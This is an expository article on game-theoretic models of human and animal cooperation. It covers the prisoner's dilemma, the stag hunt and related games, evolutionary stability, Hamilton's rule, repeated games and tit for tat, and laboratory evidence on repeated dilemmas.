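# Prisoner's dilemma and mutual-benefit models of cooperation, and what explains cooperation in humans

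## The basic games and the meanings of cooperation, altruism and mutual benefit

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and persists at least partly because of that benefit. Biologists, economists, anthropologists and philosophers have all tried to explain it, because helpers often give up food, time or safety. Many of their explanations draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and particularly on two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player is worse off for helping, whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, a player is better off helping if the other helps too. The stag hunt is the best-known mutualistic model, in which helpers gain from the direct effects of their own help, without anyone having to reward or punish them for what they did earlier. Researchers who model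 human cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma have to explain why people make sacrifices, while those who model it as a stag hunt have to explain how people come to trust each other enough to begin and how they share what they gain.

Both ways of thinking are older than game theory. Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, gives the example of two men who row a boat together "by an agreement or convention", though neither has promised the other anything. Rousseau, in *Discourse on Inequality, No 2*, imagines early humans hunting a deer. Each man sees that he must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed, but if a hare comes within reach he goes after it, and cares little that his companions lose their prey. Rousseau thought such people were "perfect strangers to foresight" and kept to a common undertaking only while it served their present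 interest.

The stories leave out most of what we would need to know to say why each man would do his part. A hunter's choice depends on how much a hare is worth compared with his share of the deer, and on whether he expects the others to stay. A rower's choice depends on whether the boat moves with only one man rowing, and on whether he would rather sit still while the other works.

### Four games

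In the basic games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect (withhold the benefit), and each receives one of four payoffs. Each gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S (sucker) and the defector gets T (temptation). These names suit the prisoner's dilemma but fit other games poorly.

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2007) sets out three of the games below. In all three, a cooperator gets 3 when paired with another cooperator and 1 when paired with a defector; only the defector's payoffs change. The snowdrift game adds the one combination missing from Skyrms's tables.

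| Game | R | S | T | P | Order of payoffs | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmony game | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | R above T, S above P | Cooperate, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | R above T, T at least P, P above S | Do what the other does |
| Snowdrift game | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | T above R, R above S, S above P | Do the opposite of the other |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | T above R, R above P, P above S | Defect, whatever the other does |

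The games differ in how R compares with T, which determines a player's best move if the other cooperates, and in how S compares with P, which determines the best move if the other defects.

Skyrms uses Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat to show how small changes turn one game into another. The men have been out fishing, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. They sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars. Each prefers to row whether or not the other does, because he can row them both home alone and they get there sooner if both row. This is the harmony game, which Skyrms calls prisoner's delight. If the men instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. Each should then row only if the other does, and the game is a stag hunt. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each man has his own pair of oars again, but no dinner is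 waiting and both are very tired. They could camp where they are. Both would like to be back on the other shore, but each prefers not to row, whatever the other does.

A fourth boat, not one of Skyrms's, illustrates the snowdrift game. Each man has his own oars and would row alone rather than miss dinner, but would prefer to rest while the other rows. In the usual version, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would shovel alone rather than spend the night in the car, but hopes the other will do it. The game of chicken has the same order of payoffs.

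The first two boats differ in where the men sit and how many oars each holds, but the men's characters are the same in both. So an observer cannot tell which game two men are in just by seeing them row. He has to find out what each would have got by stopping, which is hard to measure for most cooperation in nature and in human history.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, tried out the prisoner's dilemma on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two arrested partners in crime that gave the game its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which each prisoner goes free if he alone confesses and gets a long sentence if he alone stays silent. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each does better by confessing,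 whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

### Equilibrium, stability and change

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can do better by changing only his own move. The only equilibrium is mutual cooperation in the harmony game and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. The snowdrift game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which both choose at random.

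Some theorists criticize the prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a true dilemma, so the "problem" of getting rational players to reach it has no solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this criticism to Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, among others. A stag hunt may then be the better model for situations in which people find cooperation difficult but still manage it. The criticism has force against attempts to prove that self-interested players should cooperate in a single dilemma, but less against biologists' and anthropologists' attempts to explain what maintains the costly help they observe.

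Biologists need a notion of equilibrium that does not depend on anybody's reasoning. John Maynard Smith and George Price provided one in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, state it as follows. Write W(x′, x) for the fitness of a rare mutant that plays x′ where almost everyone plays x. The strategy x\* is evolutionarily stable if

- no mutant does better in a population of x\* than x\* itself does: W(x′, x\*) ≤ W(x\*, x\*); and
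- where a mutant does equally well, x\* does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself: W(x\*, x′) > W(x′, x′).

The first condition is the Nash condition. The second covers ties, because a mutant that does exactly as well as the residents could otherwise become more common through drift.

Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation is evolutionarily stable in the harmony game. In the stag hunt, either is stable once nearly everyone does it. Neither is stable in the snowdrift game, because a rare defector gets 4 while the cooperators around it get 3, and a rare cooperator gets 1 while the defectors around it get 0. If partners meet at random and a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 1 + 2x and defectors average 4x, which are equal when x is one half. Cooperators increase when their share is below half and decline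 when it is above half, so the population settles with half its members cooperating, or with everyone cooperating half the time. The Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to model fights over a resource, has a similar outcome. Leimar and McNamara note that when the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize, the stable strategy is a random mixture of fighting and yielding.

Predicting how a population will change, as well as where it can remain stable, requires an assumption about how strategies spread. The usual assumption is that strategies earning more than the average become more common and those earning less become rarer. In the replicator dynamics, the version that theorists have studied most, the share of cooperators x changes at a rate equal to x(1 − x) times the amount by which the cooperators' average payoff exceeds the defectors'. The same mathematics can describe genes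 spreading through differences in reproduction or people copying whoever is doing well.

If a large population pairs off at random under this rule, cooperation takes over in the harmony game and defection takes over in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection wins in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, and a defector earns more than a cooperator against any partner. Skyrms concludes that every account of how cooperation evolves in a prisoner's dilemma must use either an interaction that is not really a prisoner's dilemma or pairings that are not random.

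### How many cooperators a stag hunt needs

In the stag hunt the outcome depends on where the population starts, and a few lines of algebra give the dividing point. Let x again be the share of cooperators and let partners meet at random. A cooperator expects xR + (1 − x)S. A defector expects xT + (1 − x)P. Cooperation spreads when the first is larger, that is, when

x(R − T) > (1 − x)(P − S),

and solving for x gives

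x > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and R − T is what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting. The larger the loss relative to the gain, the more common cooperators must be before cooperating is the better choice.

*The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) assigns payoffs to Rousseau's stag hunt. Two people who hunt stag together get 4 each, someone who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag therefore gives the higher average payoff only if more than three quarters of the population hunts stag. At 80 per cent, a stag hunter averages 3.2, compared with the hare hunter's 3. At 70 per cent, the stag hunter averages 2.8, so stag hunting declines, and because each defection makes the next more attractive,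 the decline continues until nobody hunts stag. If each share of the stag were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to one half, and at 12 it would be one quarter. The threshold stays above zero as long as a lone stag hunter does worse than a hare hunter.

The formula also applies to one person deciding once, if x is his confidence that his partner will keep to his post. He should hunt stag only if he is more than 75 per cent sure. Cooperation here is consistent with self-interest but still needs trust. The need for trust is also why the number of hunters matters, as Hume recognised when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

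If he has no idea what his partner will do and treats both moves as equally likely, stag has an average payoff of 2 and hare one of 3, so he should take the hare. Game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium here, meaning that its strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either way. Defection is risk-dominant in a stag hunt whenever T + P is greater than R + S (6 against 4 here), or equivalently whenever the threshold is above one half. In the rowing version, with payoffs of 3, 1, 2 and 2, the threshold is exactly one half and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A still more cautious player, who looks only at the worst outcome of each choice, would defect in every stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason not to use this rule: it suits games in which the opponent gains from one's losses, and a fellow stag hunter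 does not.

Risk dominance also matters for populations. A population that starts with more than 75 per cent stag hunters moves towards stag hunting, and one that starts with fewer moves towards hare hunting, so the range of starting points that leads to hare is three times as wide. If members of a large population occasionally err or experiment at random, a run of such deviations will carry it from stag to hare far more often than back. Skyrms infers that in the long run such a population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

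In a series of laboratory experiments that Skyrms describes, however, hunting stag was the most frequent choice in the first round, despite the risk. When subjects then played repeatedly with random partners from their group, some groups ended with everyone hunting stag and others with everyone hunting hare, depending on how many members had hunted stag at the start. The threshold therefore seems to describe real groups fairly well, but risk dominance predicts people's first choices poorly. The long-run result also assumes that people meet at random, but they rarely find hunting partners that way.

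### The donation game and Hamilton's rule

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game. Each player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, where b is larger than c. R is b − c, S is −c, T is b and P is 0. Skyrms's dilemma above has this form, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and two units added to every payoff. An exchange of caps described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has this form. Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap without knowing whether the other will. Both prefer a swap to no swap, but each would most like to end up with two caps.

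A donor is always worse off by c than if he had kept his cap, so donors can increase only if the benefits of donation fall on donors more often than chance would bring about. William Hamilton worked out in 1964 how often that must be. Let r, the relatedness, measure how much more likely than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry the helper's genes. A donor then meets another donor with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a non-donor meets one with probability (1 − r)x. Multiply the difference, r, by the benefit and subtract the cost, and donors come out ahead when

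rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a brother must increase his fitness by more than twice what the helper loses. For a full cousin, whose relatedness is one eighth, the gain must be more than eight times the loss. Kinship is the most common source of the correlation, but others are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of a gene that makes its bearers both altruistic and fond of a particular feeding ground, so that altruists keep meeting each other.

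### Altruism and mutual benefit

Hamilton's rule explains how selection can favour an act that leaves the actor with fewer offspring. Biologists call such an act altruism, but other writers have used the word in several senses, and some disagreements about human cooperation are about vocabulary. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) tried to clear up the confusion by returning to Hamilton's classification, which sorts behaviour by how it affects the direct reproduction of the actor and the recipient.

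| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The effects in the table are absolute and cover the actor's whole lifetime. They depend on whether he leaves more or fewer offspring than he otherwise would have, not on whether he does better or worse than his companions.

The condition about absolute effects excludes what the biologist David Sloan Wilson named weak altruism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act adds 10 units to the actor's fitness and 20 to the partner's. Two actors get 30 each, two idlers get nothing, and in a mixed pair the actor gets 10 and the idler 20. An individual does better by acting whichever partner it has, getting 30 rather than 20 with an actor and 10 rather than 0 with an idler, so this is a harmony game and the behaviour spreads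 even when pairs form at random. West and colleagues therefore count it as mutual benefit. Wilson objects that actors do worse than their partners in mixed pairs, and that acting spreads only because pairs containing actors produce more offspring. His arithmetic is right, but calling the act altruistic for that reason gives it the same name as an act that reduces the actor's offspring, and the two need different conditions to evolve.

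In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals might take turns at helping, each preferring to help those who had helped before, and he named this reciprocal altruism. The helper loses something at first, but helping brings him later help that is worth more. West and colleagues point out that he therefore gains over his lifetime, so under the lifetime condition the behaviour is mutually beneficial and the name is a misnomer. A single act of help can look like a move in a prisoner's dilemma and still belong to a relationship that benefits both sides. West and colleagues add that this doesn't make the behaviour easier to explain, because showing a long-term direct benefit can be harder than showing a benefit to kin. The lifetime condition is also hard to apply, because field biologists can seldom measure lifetime reproduction.

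Cooperation is a broader term than altruism or mutual benefit. West and colleagues use it for behaviour that benefits a recipient and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit, whether the actor gains or loses. Beetles feed on elephant dung, but elephants don't produce dung because it feeds beetles, so the beetles receive only a by-product benefit. On this definition, a player who makes the move labelled "cooperate" in a harmony game may not be cooperating in the biological sense. For example, a man who rows to get his own dinner would row even if nobody else in the boat benefited.

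In everyday speech, "altruism" refers instead to a motive. Psychological altruism is helping someone out of concern for their welfare. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. A psychological egoist holds that Pam's ultimate goal was to benefit herself, whether or not she knew it, while a psychological altruist holds that it may have been Jim's safety. That dispute is not about reproduction. A sterile worker ant is an altruist in the biological sense but presumably has no intentions. If a woman nurses a sick friend out of pure affection and the friend later saves her life, her motive is altruistic but her act is mutually beneficial. West and colleagues describe confusions of this kind as mixing up proximate explanations, which concern the mechanism that produces a behaviour, with ultimate explanations, which concern why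 selection favoured it.

Motives can nonetheless change which game people are playing. If the payoffs in Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma are money, and each player values a unit for the other at three quarters of a unit for himself, then cooperating with a cooperator is worth 5.25 to a player and defecting is worth 4.75. Against a defector, the figures are 4 and 3.5. He should cooperate either way, so the players' preferences make this a harmony game even though the cash payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cooperates in a game with such cash payoffs has therefore not necessarily acted against his own preferences, because they may differ from the cash payoffs.

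### What each game leaves to explain

In a harmony game, self-interest is enough to explain why individuals cooperate. We still need to explain how the situation arose and why helping benefits the helper there but not elsewhere. In a snowdrift game, some cooperation is expected, and the difficulty is explaining who does the work and who rests.

The stag hunt explains why cooperation lasts once it is common, but not how it became common among people who were all hunting hare, when the first to switch to stag would have gone hungry. It also doesn't explain how hunters divide the stag. The symmetric game assumes equal shares, but a hunter who expects a poor share may prefer to hunt hare.

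Cooperation is hardest to explain in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the only stable outcome when players are paired at random. An explanation must show either that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, or that the stated payoffs omit part of what is at stake. The most common reason for such an omission is that the players expect to meet again.

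## How repetition changes a prisoner's dilemma

When Trivers proposed in 1971 that unrelated animals might take turns helping, he assumed that the same animals would keep meeting. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton modeled this idea as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the same two players play another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. A pair plays 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Biologists call helping direct reciprocity when it depends on whether the same partner helped before.

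*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the reasoning about repeated interaction back to Hobbes and Hume. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks he may reasonably break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody would take the Foole into a society for common defence, except by mistake. Hume says he will do another man a service "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees a service in return.

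### Strategies for a repeated game

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that fixes a player's move after every possible history of play, so even a short game has a huge number of possible strategies. Three are enough to explain most of the theory. A player who uses "always defect" defects in every round, whatever the partner has done. A player who uses "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. A "trigger" player cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

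Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs and had each program play every other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both tournaments, even though all 63 entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success to four qualities: it never defected first, it retaliated at once, it forgave at once, and opponents could easily work out what it was doing. But in a rerun twenty years later that stayed close to Axelrod's rules, tit for tat finished fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of the two top programs played tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to whatever worked best against that type. How well a strategy does depends on its opponents, and no strategy is best against all of them. To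 explain cooperation, though, we only need some reciprocal strategy that can compete with defectors.

Trigger is the easiest one to analyse. A trigger player who meets another earns R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. If he defects instead, he gets T once and P in every round after that. He has no reason to defect if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The more a player gains by cheating once, the more likely another meeting must be for cooperation to last. In the donation game, where a helper gives up c so that the other player gains b, the chance of another meeting, δ, must be at least c/b, or equivalently δb ≥ c. This looks like Hamilton's rule with δ in place of relatedness, except that the benefit goes to the helper himself rather than to a relative.

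Tit for tat has to meet a second condition, because a player could also exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. Alternating is no better than always cooperating if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). In the donation game this is c/b again, so the two conditions are the same.

### From dilemma to stag hunt

Skyrms works through a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two tired rowers' dilemma (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2). He allows only two strategies, trigger and always defect, and sets δ at 0.6, so that a pair plays two and a half rounds on average. Two trigger players then get an average total of 7.5 each, and two defectors get 5 each. When a trigger player meets a defector, the trigger player gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 4. The defector gets 4 in the first round and the same 2s later, for an average total of 7.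 The repeated dilemma is therefore a stag hunt, because the best reply to trigger is trigger (7.5 rather than 7) and the best reply to always defect is always defect (5 rather than 4).

The table gives the totals for other values of δ. The last column shows the share of the population that must play trigger for trigger to do better than defection, calculated with the formula for the dividing point in a stag hunt.

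| δ | Trigger against trigger | Trigger against defector | Defector against trigger | Defector against defector | Share of trigger players needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Two thirds |
| 0.67 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 | One half |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 12 | 10 | One quarter |
| 0.9 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 20 | One ninth |

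The share falls because a trigger player who meets a defector loses P − S only once, however long the game lasts, while two trigger players each keep earning R − P more than defectors would in every later round. The share never falls to zero, because a single trigger player among defectors does worse than they do even if δ is 0.99.

A player who thinks his partner equally likely to use either strategy should compare the sums of the payoffs in each case. Trigger comes out ahead if (R − P)/(1 − δ) is greater than T − S, or in other words if

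δ > (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

This is the point above which trigger is risk-dominant. For the rowers it is two thirds, while trigger becomes an equilibrium at one half. Between these values, two people who trust each other can keep cooperating, but somebody who has no idea what to expect should defect. The payoff S appears only in the second formula because a player who is sure of his partner never expects to cooperate alone.

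Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of the stag hunt. This is right if the stag hunt is understood as a game between strategies for a whole relationship. Each act of help still leaves the helper worse off in that round, and he would stop helping if his partner didn't respond. A mutualistic model needs no such response, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not one, even if its total payoffs are ordered like those of a stag hunt. We still have to explain how partners enforce the exchange.

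The calculations also assume that a player can survive losing the first round. *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"* (2019) quotes an example from Duncan Sabien in which some players can't. Five hunters each spend 5 units to hunt a stag, which brings each of them 10 if nobody leaves his post. The richest starts with 15 units and the poorest, Elliott, with 5. If one of the others leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, and Elliott is left with 0.6 of a unit, his share of the rabbit. That is too little even for a rabbit hunt, which takes 1. Future rounds matter little to a player who would be out of the game after one failure, so we should expect the poor to need more assurance than the rich before they take part.

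### When defectors copy too

In *Pathways to social evolution*, Van Cleve and Akçay (2014) model defectors who, unlike those in the trigger model, respond when someone helps them. Each individual has a built-in preference for cooperating or defecting, but with probability ρ sets it aside and copies the partner's last move. Pairs play the donation game for so long that only the average payoff per round matters.

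Two cooperators always help each other and each average b − c per round, while two defectors average 0. In a mixed pair, the cooperator ends up helping in 1/(1 + ρ) of the rounds and the defector in ρ/(1 + ρ) of them. The cooperator therefore averages (ρb − c)/(1 + ρ) and the defector (b − ρc)/(1 + ρ).

An individual who cooperates instead of defecting gains (ρb − c)/(1 + ρ) per round if the partner is a defector. The gain is the same if the partner is a cooperator, where it equals b − c minus the defector's average payoff. It is negative when ρ is below c/b and positive when ρ is above c/b, so the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game without becoming a stag hunt. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the change happens at ρ = 0.5. A lone cooperator among defectors loses about 0.14 per round at ρ = 0.4 and gains 0.125 at ρ = 0.6.

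Cooperation is hard to start in a population of defectors because the first trigger player helps people who never help back. Van Cleve and Akçay remove this difficulty by assuming that the habit of copying is already widespread, and they treat the evolution of that habit separately. The defectors in their population are also copiers, so the first cooperator gets some of his help returned.

A stag hunt can appear in their model if two helpers achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Suppose each gets a bonus when both help. With the same benefit and cost and a ρ of 0.4, a bonus between about 0.18 and 0.7 produces a stag hunt. A smaller bonus leaves a prisoner's dilemma, and a larger one produces a harmony game. If ρ is above c/b, no bonus can produce a stag hunt, though a penalty for joint help can produce a snowdrift game.

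Van Cleve and Akçay also let cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, as relatives do. Helping then spreads if b/c is greater than (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ). If r is one quarter and nobody copies, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. The same is true if ρ is one quarter and the players are unrelated. If both are one quarter, the benefit has to be more than 2.125 times the cost. Relatedness and reciprocity together therefore help cooperation more than either does alone, but slightly less than if their effects simply added, which would lower the threshold to 2.

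Whether repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt therefore depends on which strategies the modeller allows. It does if players choose between trigger and always defect and δ is high enough, but with universal copying and additive payoffs it doesn't at any value of ρ.

### The folk theorem and the last round

Allowing more strategies also creates more equilibria, and many of them are unfair. In an example from Demski (2020), *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Alice cooperates in only two rounds out of three but requires Bob to cooperate in all of them. If he ever defects, she defects forever. With the rowers' payoffs, which add one to each of Demski's, Alice averages 3⅓ per round and Bob 2⅓. Permanent mutual defection would give Bob only 2 per round, so he should accept the arrangement if he cares enough about future rounds.

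The general result is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it before anyone wrote it down. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, recounts its history. In 1971 James Friedman published a version in which players threaten to go back to an equilibrium of the single game. Any outcome that every player prefers to that equilibrium can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game, if players give enough weight to the future. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this in 1986 to any outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others can hold him down to, which is P in a prisoner's dilemma. With David Levine, they later proved versions for players who see only an unreliable public signal of what others did.

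The folk theorem shows that self-interested partners can sustain cooperation. It is a poor explanation of why they do, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, as is nearly every arrangement in between. Something else must explain why some partners cooperate fully and others not at all.

The argument also holds only if the players don't know which round will be last. If both know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they will defect in round 99 as well, and so on back to the first round. Yet when Flood and Dresher tried out the dilemma on two colleagues in 1950, the pair played exactly 100 rounds, both cooperating in 60 and both defecting in only 14. Flood thought this counted against the theory of equilibrium. John Nash replied that the two men had really played one long game, in which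 trigger strategies were "very nearly at equilibrium" and nobody could be expected to reason backwards through a hundred rounds.

Theorists have since worked out several of Nash's suggestions. Players can cooperate until close to a known end if they ignore very small gains, if their strategies are too simple to count the rounds, or if each suspects that the other may be using tit for tat. Most people probably depart from perfect rationality in these modest ways, so the backward argument is not a strong reason to expect defection in long relationships. But each condition also permits equilibria with very little cooperation.

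### Drift, mistakes and the return of defection

Axelrod and Hamilton argued that tit for tat was evolutionarily stable. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that when future rounds are likely enough, no pure strategy (a fixed rule that leaves nothing to chance) is evolutionarily stable. For any such rule, there are others that behave identically as long as everybody is cooperating. Selection doesn't favor any of these rules over the others until some third type appears.

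In a population that plays tit for tat, with the rowers' payoffs and a δ of 0.8, everyone cooperates and gets 15. This remains true if a few tolerant players appear, who retaliate only after two defections in a row. The tolerant players gain an advantage if some suspicious players also appear, who defect in the first round and play tit for tat afterwards. A tit-for-tat player who meets a suspicious player falls into alternating retaliation and gets about 11.7. A tolerant player doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from then on and the tolerant player gets 13. The tolerant players therefore spread, but once they are common, anyone who defects every other round can exploit them without being punished.

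Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed that some strategies are stable in a weaker sense: a small enough group of invaders can't eliminate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategies with any level of cooperation, including none, can be stable in this way, but no strategy can resist every invading group as large as the group using it. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once can resist any group almost that large when δ is close to one.

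Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Over a long game, even a tiny rate of error lowers each player's average payoff to (R + S + T + P)/4. For the rowers that is 2.5, halfway between the payoffs for full cooperation and full defection. Between trigger players, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. In 1985, Per Molander calculated how much forgiveness would help. With the rowers' payoffs, a player in a long game can forgive up to half of his partner's defections, but forgiving more invites exploitation.

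Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the early 1990s. In most of their first runs, the strategy of always defecting took over. But if the starting population included a strategy very close to tit for tat, that strategy survived in small numbers until the defectors had no one left to exploit, and then spread. A more forgiving version of tit for tat later replaced it. The success of reciprocity also puts it at risk, because without defectors, players who cooperate unconditionally do as well as anyone and can become common by chance. Defectors can then return and exploit them.

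In a second series, Nowak and Sigmund let players take their own last move into account as well. About 90 per cent of the runs reached steady cooperation, and in over 90 per cent of those the players used something close to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats the last move if it earned R or T and changes it if it earned P or S. Two such players return to cooperation within two rounds of a mistaken defection. A win-stay, lose-shift player who mistakenly defects against an unconditional helper earns T and keeps defecting, so unconditional helpers can't spread among these players. In Bruce Linster's simulations, where players never made mistakes, trigger was the most common strategy instead.

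In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) found in simulations that when everyone interacts with everyone, cooperation does well if the population is large and the benefit from helping is high. In small populations, a player can get ahead by holding others back, and cooperation suffers. When they divided the population into groups that sometimes copied one another, and let players remember three rounds, cooperation came close to its maximum even with a low benefit.

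Most models have both partners move at once, but vampire bats sharing blood and primates grooming each other take turns. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, note that tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift can fail in such cases because the partners' moves get out of step. In their simulations of players who take turns, the cooperation rate was 13 per cent when the benefit of helping was always low and 28 per cent when it was always high. The rate reached 48 per cent when cooperation kept the benefit high and defection reduced it.

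Chance can also move a whole population from one equilibrium to the other, as it does in a single stag hunt. In a group of 100 people who use either trigger or always defect, with a δ of 0.6, 34 people must switch at once to move the group from trigger to defection, but 67 must switch at once to move it back. In the long run, the group therefore spends nearly all its time defecting. If δ is above two thirds, trigger is harder to displace than defection.

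Who deals with whom affects how long this takes and whether it happens at all. Skyrms reports Glenn Ellison's finding that stag hunters arranged in a circle, who play only with their neighbours, end up hunting hare as a large mixed population would, but much sooner. In another arrangement, everyone plays with one central person, who changes his mind much less often than the rest. If he switches to stag, the others follow within about two rounds, and they also follow if he switches back to hare. This group spends about half its time hunting stag.

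### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Oscar Volij proved that if players use strategies that simple machines could carry out, only always defecting survives rare random changes in the long run. Other theorists expect very patient players to cooperate.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested the two thresholds on 266 undergraduates at New York University. The students played anonymously through computers, and after each round the game continued with probability δ. T was always 50 points, P 25 and S 12. The experiment used all six combinations of R (32, 40 or 48) and δ (one half or three quarters). When a game ended, each student started another with a randomly drawn partner. Students played between 23 and 77 games each, which gave them time to learn.

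| Points for mutual cooperation | δ needed for an equilibrium | δ needed for risk dominance | Cooperation when δ is one half | Cooperation when δ is three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium only |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | Equilibrium only | Equilibrium and risk-dominant |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | Equilibrium and risk-dominant | Equilibrium and risk-dominant |

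In the one combination where cooperation was not an equilibrium, students learned to defect, and cooperation fell to the low levels usual in single dilemmas. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, in some cases it still stayed low even after long experience. Where it was also risk-dominant, it rose on average, but in several of those sessions it fell and ended far from complete. Students reached high levels of cooperation only when both R and δ were high enough. Being an equilibrium therefore seems to be necessary for cooperation to last, and risk dominance better predicts where it will grow, but meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee cooperation.

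Other experiments support the second threshold more directly. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo changed only S, which affects whether mutual cooperation is risk-dominant but not whether it is an equilibrium. The level of cooperation changed, so players evidently worry about cooperating alone.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a dilemma that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had studied in 1978. With that dilemma's payoffs, the equilibrium threshold is one third and the risk-dominance threshold is one half.

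| Estimated first-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time, largely regardless of how long the game is likely to last. With experience they cooperate much less in short games and much more in long ones. This explains why Roth and Murnighan found a weak effect. Their subjects played only one game in each condition, and cooperation rose from 19 per cent at the lowest δ to 36 per cent at the highest. About three quarters of the pooled subjects came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own papers, but the main results are the same in other researchers' data alone.

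Cooperation depends on whether the ending is uncertain, not just on the number of rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in fixed-length games that lasted equally long on average. At a δ of 0.75, where a game lasts four rounds on average, people cooperated about four times as often as in one-round games. John Duffy and Jack Ochs found that cooperation grew with experience when people kept one partner throughout a game, but not when they changed partners every round.

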